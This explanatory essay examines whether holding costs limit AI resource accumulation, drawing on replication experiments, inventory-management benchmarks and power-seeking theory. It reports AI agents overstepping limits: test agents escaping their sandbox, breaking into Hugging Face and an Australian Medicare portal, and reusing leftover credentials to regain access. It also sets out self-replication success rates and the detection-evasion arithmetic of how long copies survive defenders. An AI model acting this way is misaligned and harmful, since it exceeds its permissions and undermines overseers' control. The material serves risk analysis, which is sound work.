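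An agent that lives on its earnings needs a reserve because it owes rent even in weeks when it earns little. Suppose renting an A100 costs $252 a week, and weekly income averages $300 with a standard deviation of $200. If income is normally distributed and each week is independent, a reserve of $1,920, less than eight weeks' rent, keeps the chance that the agent ever runs out below 1 percent. Each further $290 roughly halves that chance, much as each half gram of fat halved the small bird's chance of starving. But if average income only equaled the rent, any reserve would eventually run out.

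Money costs little to keep. Qu and colleagues expect such agents to use cryptocurrency wallets. A wallet of this kind belongs to whoever has the key, and the currency's own rules give nobody a way to disable it. But if an agent runs on a single machine and the hosting company shuts that machine down, the agent stops, whatever its balance.

An agent that earns more than its rent could also pay for another copy. Suppose that when n copies are running, each earns $3 minus n cents an hour, because they compete for the same work, and each pays $1.50 an hour in rent. If each copy has its own wallet and starts another whenever the new one would cover its rent, the number grows to 150, at which point none makes a profit. If the copies share one wallet, their total profit is highest at 75, because each copy after that would reduce the others' earnings by more than the profit it adds. A single grain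 storer stopped at half the competitive stock for the same reason. Qu and colleagues describe both arrangements, and think a wallet shared with the developer is likely to come first because the developer profits from it.

### What the replication tests have measured

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, tracks how well models perform the separate steps of replication. It uses 11 simplified tasks, including passing a financial company's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud company. The best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, while two models from summer 2025 succeeded more than 60 percent of the time.

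The models were best at obtaining money and computing power. They were worse at installing themselves on a new machine and keeping access to it, so they could acquire resources more reliably than they could keep them. The institute judged them unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete all the steps in sequence without anyone noticing.

Air and colleagues later tested the steps together in a May 2026 paper. They told an agent to break into a deliberately vulnerable machine, copy a model onto it and start the copy. Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT models couldn't copy their own weights, which stay with the companies, so they copied Qwen, a freely available model.

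| Model doing the copying | Released | Success, excluding refusals | Success, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% | 15% |

Most of the improvement came after the weights had been transferred. When Opus 4.5 didn't refuse, it got the weights onto the target machine in 86 percent of runs but had a working copy in only 16 percent. Opus 4.6 usually produced a working copy, so at least on easy targets, installation was no longer the obstacle the institute had found in 2025. A small version of Qwen that runs on one A100 also copied itself in 33 percent of runs. In one demonstration, it spread from machine to machine three times in 2 hours and 41 minutes, without human help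 after the first instruction.

The targets were much easier than real ones. Each had a single weakness and no defenses, and the agent was given its address. A run counted as a success once the copy answered a request, and nobody tried to remove the copy afterward. The experiment measured how well agents can make copies, but not how long those copies would last or whether agents would make them unprompted. Air and colleagues note that the AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts in its own tests.

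According to Qu and colleagues, a line of copies survives if new ones start faster than defenders shut old ones down, which means each copy has to start more than one other, on average, before it is lost. Suppose a copy lasts 14 days. If it succeeds on 33 percent of the suitable machines it finds, it has to find a suitable machine at least every 4.6 days. At a success rate of 81 percent, it has to find one about every 11 days, and at 6 percent, about every 20 hours.

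Copying took 30 to 60 minutes in the experiments, so faster copying would make little difference to these numbers. The supply of machines would matter more. Air and colleagues say that few servers on the internet have suitable chips, and that finding ones that are both reachable and vulnerable is probably the main bottleneck, though they didn't test that step.

### Credentials and files

A credential costs almost nothing to keep and doesn't wear out, but its owner can cancel it at any time. Extra copies offer no protection, because cancelling the credential disables them all. A company may also cancel several different credentials at once. After the July 2026 intrusion described below, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the company had replaced the affected credentials and begun replacing others as a precaution.

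How long a leaked key stays useful depends on when its owner notices. METR (2026) reports that in March a flaw in an app exposed one of METR's keys on the public internet for several days. The key gave access to METR's account for publicly available AI models. An attacker found the app, and METR suspects he was searching new websites for such keys. One case can't show how long leaked keys usually last, and leaks that owners never notice go unreported. Whoever holds a leaked key has a reason to use it soon, as with Axelrod and Iliev's digital tools.

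Weights and other files are also cheap to keep, in their case because they need little storage hardware. The larger Qwen model in Air and colleagues' experiments takes up about 119 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Storage costs would hardly limit how many copies an agent kept, although each further copy, like each further spare part in the workshop, is less likely to be needed than the one before.

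An AI system doesn't need to keep a stock of weights that anyone can download. In some of Air and colleagues' experiments, agents downloaded the model from a public website instead of copying it from the first machine. They could rely on the website as a workshop relies on a supplier who delivers overnight. The expense comes from running the model. Two H100s at a combined $5 an hour cost $120 a day, however many copies of the file exist.

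### How long intruders go unnoticed

Mandiant, a Google company that investigates computer break-ins, measures how long intruders are in a network before someone detects them. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives a median of 14 days for 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for spies and for North Korean workers who get IT jobs under false pretenses.

If the chance of discovery is the same every day, a median of 14 days implies a loss hazard of 4.8 percent per day and an average stay of 20 days. A median of 122 days implies 0.57 percent per day and an average stay of 176 days. An intruder who got into one new network a week would end up with access to about 3 networks at a time in the first case and about 25 in the second, however many she wanted. Even at the slower rate, she would have an 87 percent chance of losing any given network within a year, which makes interest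 of 5 percent a minor holding cost by comparison.

The real hazard may be lower, because the sample includes only intrusions that someone found. If another 40 stay hidden for every 60 in the sample, and the pattern of discovery among the 60 is the same, the median stay for all 100 would be about 36 days instead of 14. Very long stays are also hard to date, because companies typically keep their logs for only 90 days. Kutscher describes spying software that stayed in place for nearly 400 days.

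The 14-day median also mixes different kinds of discovery. Extortionists reveal themselves when they demand payment, so a short stay may reflect when they chose to do so more than how closely the victim was watching. In 2025, organizations found the first evidence themselves in 52 percent of cases. These figures mostly describe human intruders, since Mandiant doesn't regard AI as the direct cause of that year's breaches.

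### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI says in its technical report that the agents were trying to solve the tasks in the test. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports METR's finding that about 700 agents took part over six days. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

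OpenAI supplied the computing power for the tests, so the agents didn't have to earn money to pay for it. They were more like an employee misusing a company's machines than like Qu and colleagues' self-supporting agent.

The table gives the times for this intrusion, for an earlier one inside OpenAI, and for the Medicare case discussed below.

| Where agents gained access | Start | First known detection | End of access |
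|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal software store | 26 June | 27 June | 5 July |
| Hugging Face's servers | 11 July | By 16 July | By 16 July, according to Hugging Face |
| Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June, Australian time | By 12 August | No sign of lasting access |

In the first case, the agents were detected long before they lost their access. A monitoring tool raised an alert within a day or so of the agents gaining administrator access, but the staff on duty decided they didn't need to stop the test. The agents kept their access until 5 July, after the volume of their activity knocked the software store offline. OpenAI then revoked their credentials and fixed the weaknesses it knew about. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and the next day agents reached the internet again.

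The risk of detection is therefore a holding cost only if someone acts on what they find. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) makes a similar point about the company's response. The agents also lost one set of resources and soon gained another, so a single seizure had little lasting effect on how much they held.

Hugging Face noticed the break-in on its own and announced it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, nine days after the break-in began, while investigating a separate alert on its own systems.

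OpenAI's findings give an idea of what the agents had built up. On 20 July its staff removed 22 administrator accounts created by agents and disabled 311 folders of software packages that the agents had used for messages. The agents had also downloaded four private collections of Hugging Face's code. From 9 to 13 July they had kept credentials and other files in an outside storage account whose password had already been exposed.

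Most of this looks like a working stock for the tests. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, says the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets apparently connected with the test problems. The agents seem to have taken what helped with the task and left a great deal that didn't, though their limited access may explain some of what they left.

Some holdings outlasted the agents that had collected them. On 19 July, agents running a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in OpenAI's software store and used it to regain administrator access. The earlier agents needn't have meant to save anything for later. The files had no holding cost for those agents, nobody had removed the files, and they still worked.

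OpenAI also had to find all the copies of its own model, which took more than a week even with full access to its own systems. It reported shutting down every task that used that family of models by 23 July, but on 29 July it found and shut down another, little-used version. It moved the weights into restricted storage and removed the copies from their original locations.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) explains that the research groups METR and Redwood Research examined the events of 7 to 13 July at OpenAI's request. Their count of 700 agents therefore leaves out the earlier compromise and the one on 19 July.

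### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* dates the breach to 18 June. A later Information Age article, *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, uses documents released to the Australian parliament to place it early on 19 June in eastern Australia, which was still 18 June in the United States.

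OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, almost eight weeks after it happened. It emailed the agency that runs Medicare on 10 September, and staff there saw the message the next day, 12 weeks after the break-in. The government's own systems had not detected the break-in, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that investigators would look into why.

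The agent seems to have kept very little. It read statistics, file names and parts of internal program files, and created a small test file on the server. According to an OpenAI email quoted in Information Age, the company's review found no evidence of access to patient records or credentials, or of "ongoing access". If the developer's own account is right, the government had nothing to take back by the time it learned of the break-in. The delay is therefore better evidence of how likely a brief intrusion is to be noticed than of how long an agent could keep control of a machine.

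OpenAI found this case only because it searched the records of billions of test and training runs after the Hugging Face intrusion. Without that search, the case would be missing from the sample, and the known cases would make it seem that people notice such break-ins within days. An agent running on rented or stolen machines would leave no such records with its developer. The companies whose machines it used or attacked would have to find it, and in the case OpenAI found, the victim noticed nothing for twelve weeks.

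## How language models manage inventories in experiments

A holding cost limits a stock only if the holder takes it into account. The workshop, bakery and grain traders in the earlier models do so by assumption. Several research groups have tested whether language models also take holding costs into account, by giving them ordering problems with the costs stated in the instructions.

### Newsvendor orders

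Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025), in *Large Language Newsvendor*, gave the newsvendor problem to OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o and to LLaMA-8B, a much smaller model. An item sells for 12 francs, unsold items are worthless, and demand is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300. If the item costs 3 francs, a missed sale loses 9 francs of profit and an unsold item loses 3. The best order is then 225 items, which meets all demand 75 percent of the time. If the item costs 9 francs, a missed sale loses 3 francs and an unsold item loses 9, so the best order is 75.

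Each model placed orders for 15 rounds and learned the actual demand after each round. The figures for people come from an experiment Schweitzer and Cachon published in 2000.

| | Average order at a cost of 3 | Average order at a cost of 9 | With the formula, cost of 3 | With the formula, cost of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best order | 225 | 75 | 1,125 | 975 |
| GPT-4 | 182 | 175 | 1,112 | 980 |
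| GPT-4o | 176 | 169 | 1,126 | 976 |
| LLaMA-8B | 148 | 158 | 1,002 | 1,001 |
| People | 177 | 134 | | |

When the cost of each unsold item tripled, GPT-4 and GPT-4o should have cut their orders by 150 items but cut them by about 7. People cut theirs by 43, and LLaMA-8B increased its orders.

This does little harm when the item is cheap, since ordering 182 units instead of 225 reduces expected profit by only about 4 percent. But when the item costs 9 francs, any order above 151 loses money on average, and all three models' average orders were above that. An order of 175 loses about 84 francs a round on average, while the best order earns about 114.

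People's orders tend to drift toward average demand, which is about 150 here, and Liu and colleagues found the same tendency in the models. But when items were expensive, the models' average orders were above average demand, even though the best order was far below it. In one such round, GPT-4o ordered 230 items after seeing high demand, with the stated aim of balancing profit against the risk of leftover stock.

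Some of the models' better results may be luck. Liu and colleagues also tested two other patterns of demand, for which the best orders ranged from 117 to 184. GPT-4's average order stayed between 163 and 183 in all six cases, so it was bound to be close to the best order in some of them.

In the version shown in the last two columns of the table, demand ranged from 901 to 1,200 and the instructions included the formula for the best order. GPT-4o's orders then responded fully to the cost, GPT-4's nearly did, and LLaMA-8B's still hardly changed. Liu and colleagues chose the higher demand so that no order could lose money overall. But GPT-4o also came close to the best order with the formula and the original demand, so the formula probably caused most of the improvement.

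*AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on a newsvendor problem with cheap items. A score of 0 meant that a model placed the best order, and a score of 1 meant that it ordered the average demand. GPT-4o scored about 1 and GPT-4.1 about 0.4. DeepSeek-V3 scored 1.4 because it ordered less than average demand when it should have ordered more. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed no bias toward average demand. Telling Qwen 2.5 to reflect before answering lowered its score from 0.7 to about 0.26.

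The two studies differ on whether models chase the latest demand. In one, GPT-4 and GPT-4o moved their next order toward the last demand in most cases after their largest errors, while people usually left theirs unchanged. In the other, Zhao and colleagues measured the correlation between each order and the previous demand and found less chasing in models than in people.

### Ordering over many periods

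AIM-Bench also includes a problem in which leftover stock carries over, customers wait for items that are out of stock, and delivery times are unpredictable. A model pays for each unit it holds and each unit it is short.

| Model | Average stock, in periods of demand | Periods with a stockout | Average cost per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.4 | 25% | 332 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 4.1 | 29% | 542 |
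| Qwen 2.5 | 6.8 | 26% | 649 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.7 | 54% | 794 |
| GPT-4o | 4.6 | 46% | 1,090 |

Qwen held nearly three times as much stock as GPT-4.1 but ran out about as often. Extra stock does little to prevent shortages if it arrives at the wrong times, so Qwen paid more for storage and got almost no added protection.

Timing is even harder in the beer game, a classroom exercise in which a retailer orders from a wholesaler, the wholesaler from a distributor, and the distributor from a factory. Deliveries are slow, so a player whose shelves are empty may order again before the earlier orders arrive, and end up with too much stock. Small changes in customer demand can then cause large swings in orders further up the chain, which is known as the bullwhip effect.

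Zhao and colleagues measured amplification by dividing the variability of one firm's demand by that of the firm below it, so a ratio of 1 means no amplification. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which had done best on the newsvendor problem, had ratios of 19 and 29, the highest of the five models. When Qwen could see information about the other firms, its ratios fell from 14 and 23 to 4 and 11.

*Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) also finds a bullwhip effect among language models and attributes it partly to short-sighted ordering. It too finds that sharing information helps, and it describes the models' decisions as more stable than people's. But *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) reports that a model's orders can differ between runs even when demand and stocks are identical.

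### How much a lower holding cost changes the stock

In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the holding cost directly. They built 1,320 ordering problems, some from a clothing retailer's sales records, and stated the profit per sale and the holding cost in each. They compared a language model with a standard formula that estimates demand from past sales and orders up to a target. The table shows how often each method had stock left over at the end of a period, with Gemini 3 Flash as the language model.

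| Method | Holding cost equal to profit per sale | Holding cost a quarter of profit | Holding cost a nineteenth of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula alone | 47% | 53% | 60% |
| Model forecasts, formula orders | 59% | 64% | 69% |
| Formula recommends, model orders | 67% | 71% | 74% |
| Model alone | 74% | 75% | 76% |

When the holding cost fell to a nineteenth of its highest level, the model had leftovers only about 3 percentage points more often. In a one-period problem, the newsvendor rule would raise the frequency of leftovers from 50 to 95 percent. Delivery delays make those exact frequencies impossible to reach here, but the formula faced the same delays and had leftovers 13 percentage points more often. The holding cost had less effect as the model gained more control over the order.

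The measure counts how often stock was left over, not how much. The model may have changed how much it had left over more than how often, so these figures alone can't show how strongly its average stock responded to the cost.

Even so, the model earned more than the formula. On a scale where 100 percent means meeting all demand with no leftovers, the model averaged 49 percent and the formula 45 percent. In a third of the problems, a quarter of orders never arrived. The formula kept counting these orders as on their way and scored 15 percent, while the model often inferred that they were lost and scored 35 percent. With steady demand and reliable deliveries, the formula scored 80 percent and the model 65 percent. The best overall result, 54 percent, came from giving the model the formula's recommendation and letting it make the final decision.

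### Responding to disruptions

*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) tested four models by having each manage an electronics importer for 26 simulated weeks. Holding a unit costs $1 a week, even in transit, and each unit of missed demand costs $20. Ports clog up, suppliers fail and demand shifts, and the model must infer these problems from noisy weekly reports. The models had more difficulty choosing a response than recognizing a problem.

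A score of 0 means that a model spent as much as a textbook rule that keeps about 93 units in stock or on order, regardless of the warning signs. A score of 1 means that it did as well as a program given the same reports and the probability of each kind of disruption. Over 49 scored cases, GPT-5.4 averaged 0.62 and Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 0.49. Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged −0.13 and −0.23, worse than the textbook rule.

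All four models correctly named 84 to 88 percent of the disruptions in their written reasons, usually within a week, but they had trouble responding to them. When a canal closed for two weeks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro ordered 80 units on top of 117 already in transit, although demand was only about 20 a week. That is more than twice the textbook rule's target, and the importer was still paying to hold the extra units after the canal reopened.

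Claude Sonnet 5 made the opposite mistake in another case. It counted 104 units stuck behind a blocked port as available stock and stopped ordering by sea. The importer then had four weeks with no stock, each costing between $660 and $823. The total cost was $8,539, still less than the textbook rule's $9,101 but well above the better program's $6,932.

Deb and Krishnan suspect that the two weaker models mostly overpaid for protection. They base this on the models' decisions in particular cases, and did not break down the costs. Each model also played each case only once.

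### Choosing a rule instead of each order

People can also ask a model for an ordering rule that someone else will follow. *Ask, Clarify, Optimize* (2026) describes a case in which GPT-4o acknowledged that a store could hold at most 80 units, then recommended ordering up to 80 whenever the stock fell to 89 or below. This rule would call for an order at 85 units, when the stock is already above 80. The paper reports better results when the model interpreted the manager's description of the problem and separate software did the calculation.

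Models can do much better when the problem is already in mathematical form. *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (2026) gave models a complete mathematical description of each problem and asked them to write a reusable program to make the decisions. The results were close to the best possible. So a model that weighs holding costs badly when it chooses each order may still be able to write a program that handles them well.

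### Running a shop

*Vending-Bench* (2025), by Backlund and Petersson, puts a model in charge of a simulated vending machine, for which it must order stock and pay a daily fee. Each task is simple, but the models' performance often got worse over long runs. According to Deb and Krishnan, the paper ruled out the explanation that the models had run out of room for the text of their earlier work.

The daily fee is the same whether the machine is full or empty, so it gives the model a reason to keep some cash in reserve but no reason to hold less stock.

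Andon Labs, an AI safety company, later extended the test. *AutoVend* (2026) reports that Vending-Bench 2 covers a simulated year and that in its Arena version several models compete, each with one machine. These tests mainly measure how much money a model makes, and *AutoVend* points out that final results reveal little about why a model succeeded. A low balance could come from too much stock, too little stock or bad prices.

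In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The model managed the inventory and set prices, and it had to avoid bankruptcy.

*Project Vend*, by the programmer Willison, quotes some of the model's instructions, which said that the inventory had room for about 30 of each product and that orders should not be much larger than this. Because the instructions already set a limit based on storage space, even perfect obedience would not show that the model could weigh holding costs for itself.

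Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop lost money in the first phase. Employees talked the model into selling products, especially tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. This was more a pricing failure than a stock-control failure. The business became profitable in the second phase, with Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, according to The Decoder, although people could still manipulate the model. The model also had better tools by then, so the switch to newer models doesn't explain all of the improvement.

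It is harder to say how far models have improved since 2025, because the 2025 models in AIM-Bench and the 2026 models in STOCKTAKE were given different problems and measured against different standards. Two of the four 2026 models in STOCKTAKE beat a textbook rule by a wide margin, and the other two did worse than the rule. Gemini 3 Flash responded weakly to holding costs, much as GPT-4 did on the newsvendor problem, which suggests that the weakness isn't confined to the oldest models.

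### Gathering more than the task needs

None of these experiments tests whether a stated upkeep cost changes how much a model takes when it is offered more resources than its task requires. In the inventory problems, unneeded stock only lowers the model's score. In the vending simulations, making money is the task, so a model that accumulates as much as it can is following its instructions. *Vending-Bench* notes that the ability to acquire capital and manage resources could serve harmful as well as useful purposes, but the test measures that ability, not whether a model would use it unprompted.

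The experiments therefore show how well models weigh holding costs when good stock control is part of the job. A direct test of restraint would need a different design. For example, researchers could give an agent a job that needs two rented machines, let it rent up to twenty, and see whether it keeps fewer as the rent rises.

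## Do holding costs weaken the case that AI systems would accumulate resources?

The case that a capable AI system would gather more resources than its task needs rests on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that systems with very different goals would all gather money, energy and computing power because these help with almost any goal. Holding costs complicate this argument.

### Four versions of the argument

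*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) gives an early version of the case that AI systems would accumulate resources. It describes tendencies that the computer scientist Steve Omohundro expects in any advanced AI system unless its designers counteract them. In a talk on the paper, transcribed in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he argued that such systems will seek space, time, free energy and matter because almost any goal is easier to reach with more of them. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) gives the example of a chess-playing robot that could benefit from more computing power and from money for chess books and tutors.

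Neither the talk nor the 2013 essay compares the cost of keeping these things with their benefit. Omohundro recognizes the risk of loss, since he expects a system to guard its resources and spread its copies over several places. He also expects it to divide resources among its parts so that one more unit would add the same benefit in each. The same reasoning applies to the workshop's spare parts, but Omohundro uses it to divide a given total, not to determine how large the total should be.

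The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the instrumental convergence thesis its usual form in 2012. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) quotes his statement that some things make success more likely for a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom allows that expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that can't acquire resources at low cost, but he expects this cost to fall as technology improves. For example, an agent that can build a self-copying space probe could reach many star systems by building just one.

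He also argues that a system asked to make only 32 paperclips might keep gathering resources to check and recheck its work, provided this had no relevant cost. Even a small cost can make it stop. Suppose success is worth $1 million, the system starts with a 1 percent doubt that it has succeeded, and each check halves the doubt. The first check is worth $5,000, the second $2,500, and so on. If the equipment for each check costs $1, the system stops after 13 checks. If it costs one cent, the system stops after 19, and if it is free, the system never stops.

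Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned the argument into mathematics. Their model divides the universe into regions. At each step, an agent assigns some of its resources to regions and acts there:

Resources at the next step = unassigned resources + whatever the regions return

Benson-Tilsen and Soares can write that resources are "never detrimental" because their model has no holding costs. Unassigned resources carry over in full, so there is no storage charge, decay or risk of loss. The agent cares only about the final state of the universe, so delay in itself doesn't matter to it. It can also leave resources idle forever, so it never has to dispose of any.

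They do allow for the cost of acquisition. A "cheap lunch", in their terms, is a plan that may need resources to start but returns them all and at some point yields more, as a solar panel repays the energy that went into making it. They prove three results about a region whose own state doesn't matter to the agent, or matters only a little:

1. If a cheap lunch in the region fits with a best plan, and the agent doesn't care about the region, some best plan takes resources from it.
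2. If those resources also allow a better outcome elsewhere than the agent could reach without them, every best plan takes resources from the region.
3. The second result still holds if the agent cares about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than the most the region's state could matter.

The first result only establishes a tie between taking the resources and leaving them, so the smallest holding cost would tip the balance toward leaving them. The other two are sturdier. Let u be the best outcome elsewhere without the region's resources, U the outcome with them, and Δ the most that the region's state could matter. The third result requires U > u + Δ. If keeping the resources until the agent uses them costs C in the same units, the same proof works when:

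U > u + Δ + C

A holding cost therefore has the same effect as slightly more concern for the region. It can protect the region only if the region offers little.

The best-known theorems come from *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who published the final version in 2021. These theorems are about options instead of resources. An agent moves between states, each of which gives it a reward. The power of a state s is a measure of how well the agent can expect to do from there, averaged over the rewards it might have:

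Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the total reward from the best plan starting at s, R(s) is the reward at s, and γ is the weight given to a reward one step later. Thorstad explains the main result this way: if one state offers at least the same futures as another, after relabeling the states, then the first has at least as much power under most ways of assigning rewards to states. A shut-down agent has no further options, so most assignments favor avoiding shutdown.

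The step from options to resources is a conjecture by Turner and colleagues, who suggest that when γ is close to 1, the best plans tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. A γ close to 1 means that the agent is almost perfectly patient, so delay alone gives it almost no reason to avoid tying up resources. It still faces storage charges, decay and losses.

A holding cost also violates an assumption behind the word "most" in the theorems. They assume that a given reward could equally well be attached to any state, but a holding cost always applies to the states in which the agent holds a lot. Suppose an agent can hold few resources and get one possible outcome, or hold many and choose among several others. Each outcome has a random value between 0 and 1, and holding many resources subtracts a fixed amount from the value of the outcome chosen. The table shows how often holding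 many is better.

| Cost of holding many | 3 outcomes to choose from | 10 outcomes | 100 outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 91% | 99% |
| 0.10 | 65% | 81% | 89% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 66% | 74% |
| 0.50 | 27% | 41% | 49% |

Removing the bias toward holding more takes a holding cost equal to a quarter of the range of values when there are three outcomes, and about half the range when there are a hundred. A small cost has little effect in either case.

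### From "never hurts" to "always sought"

The workshop's fourth spare part saved $1 a year and cost $4 to keep. Getting that spare as a gift would do the owner no harm, because she could throw it away, but she wouldn't buy it or keep it for the whole year. The claim that extra resources never hurt requires only that an extra unit is worth at least nothing and that throwing it away is free. The claim that a holder will always seek more requires every further unit, however many she has, to be worth more than its user cost. When the user cost is zero, the two claims are nearly the same, which is why they are easy to confuse.

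If discarding things is expensive, even the first claim can be false. An agent that takes over a two-year lease on a server has to pay the rent even if it has no use for the machine.

Holding costs only partly answer the argument, because they limit how much an agent stores, and the argument is partly about how much it takes and uses over time. Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate their theorems with a "Bit Universe", in which an agent burns bits in one region to get energy and uses the energy to turn zeros into ones elsewhere. Suppose humans live in a region of 100 bits that the agent doesn't care about, and another region has 100 zeros that it wants to change. The agent burns all 100 bits. If energy disappears unless the agent uses it in the next step, the agent can burn one bit and change one zero at a time. It then never holds more than one unit of energy, but it still burns all 100 bits.

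Their estimate of what Earth offers has the same feature. They put sunlight at roughly 10 million joules per square meter of land per day, and the chemical energy in living matter at roughly 100 million joules per square meter, or about ten days of sunlight. Most of the gain would therefore come from controlling the land and using its energy as it arrived, without storing it. They conclude that the cost of acquiring these resources is unlikely to outweigh the gain, and storage costs would not change that conclusion much.

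### What the critics object to

Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, separates three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. This objection is about motives, so it would apply even if money cost nothing to keep.

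Against Turner and colleagues, he imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave. Their method of counting states implies that most agents would go to Dreamland. If that is right, providing a Dreamland would easily fix the danger. But if agents would instead recognize that Dreamland's states are much alike, then counting states is a poor guide to how agents behave. He also doubts that an agent with harmless values could easily have had the opposite values, since designers train agents and don't assign their values at random.

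Thorstad reports asking GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up cancer research. It refused and gave moral reasons, which Thorstad treats as evidence that language models have better judgment than the argument supposes. But a model's answer in conversation is weak evidence of how it will act. Training didn't stop the agents that broke into Hugging Face from taking another company's data to solve test problems.

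Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, points out that designers could give the human region in Benson-Tilsen and Soares' model a high weight. He also suggests limiting the total benefit an agent can get, which works better with holding costs than without them. If the total has a maximum and each further unit adds less than the one before, further units must eventually add almost nothing. An agent that could take and keep resources for free would still have a reason to take more, but with any flat storage charge per unit, it would stop once another unit added less than the charge.

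Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, uses decision theory to ask what an agent would choose if its desires were random. He finds a bias toward choices that leave less to chance and that preserve the agent's desires. According to Thorstad, the only other bias Gallow finds is toward keeping options open. One could reply that resources matter mainly in a sequence of choices, where having them now makes more possible later, so results about single choices don't settle whether an agent would accumulate them. Gallow also argues that disempowering humans could close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. This is closer to an argument from costs, but it concerns lost opportunities rather than the upkeep of a stock.

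Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals but doubts that it predicts much. Without knowing an agent's goals, one can't always say which of its options gives it more power. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* includes a related cautionary example, in which the action that leads to less power (2/3 rather than 3/4) is more likely to be the best one.

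The physicist Frank Tipler made an objection that does concern costs. As Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe it, resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. They answer that the agent can take the resources elsewhere and ours too. This assumes the agent has a use for everything. A workshop that wants three spares and can buy them cheaply in one town won't buy three more in the next. Benson-Tilsen and Soares are right unless holding costs limit how much the agent wants. If they do, abundance elsewhere can protect resources that are harder to take.

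### Lowering the holding cost

A capable system could reduce its holding costs by finding cheaper storage, repairing its own machines or hiding them better. Omohundro notes that a system spends resources on an efficiency improvement once and benefits from it for the rest of its existence. How much lower holding costs would enlarge the system's stock depends on which model applies. The table shows the effect of cutting the holding cost to a hundredth in each model from earlier sections, along with the AI resource that the model fits best.

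| Model | Effect of a hundredfold fall in holding cost | AI resource it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Newsvendor, normal demand | Stock grows 1.3 times | Spare credentials and backup copies for a task of uncertain size |
| Random cash flows | 4.6 times | A wallet with irregular income and payments |
| Square-root rule | 10 times | Money converted in batches to pay steady bills |
| Hoard whose size attracts raids | About 10 times | Running copies, or machines used without permission |
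| Next unit's value inversely proportional to the stock | 100 times | Data or hardware, if each tenfold increase adds the same benefit |
| Competing traders, two-year example | From nothing to about a tenth of supply | Chips that many buyers store before an expected price rise |
| Own return always above the holding cost | No limit before or after | Rented-out hardware and copies whose work pays, while demand lasts |

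The newsvendor row uses the shop whose demand averaged 100 units with a standard deviation of 20. The row on raids uses the smuggler's whisky and counts the risk as the only cost. In the traders' example, supply is 1.3 and only the storage charge falls, from 0.25 to 0.0025. Rented computing time isn't in the table because no one can store it.

A very capable system might not hold much more in reserve than a clumsy one, and it might hold less. Under the square-root rule, a system that cut both its holding cost and its fixed cost of restocking to a hundredth would keep the same stock. If it also halved the error in its demand forecasts, the reserve it held above average demand in the newsvendor model would fall by half. A system with better uses for its money also loses more by tying it up in reserves, which gives it a reason to hold less.

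Two things weaken this answer. First, the newsvendor stock changes little only if extreme needs are very rare. If they follow the 1/y² pattern described earlier, this stock also grows about tenfold. Second, a system can buy some kinds of protection that cover its whole stock at once, as cooling does in the cold store. Better secrecy or security of this kind would favor a system that already held a lot.

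### Resources that pay for themselves

Holding costs give an agent no reason to stop adding units that earn more than they cost to keep, as with the ewe and the busy server. The "cheap lunches" in Benson-Tilsen and Soares' model meet this condition, and machines that an agent uses at someone else's expense meet it even more easily.

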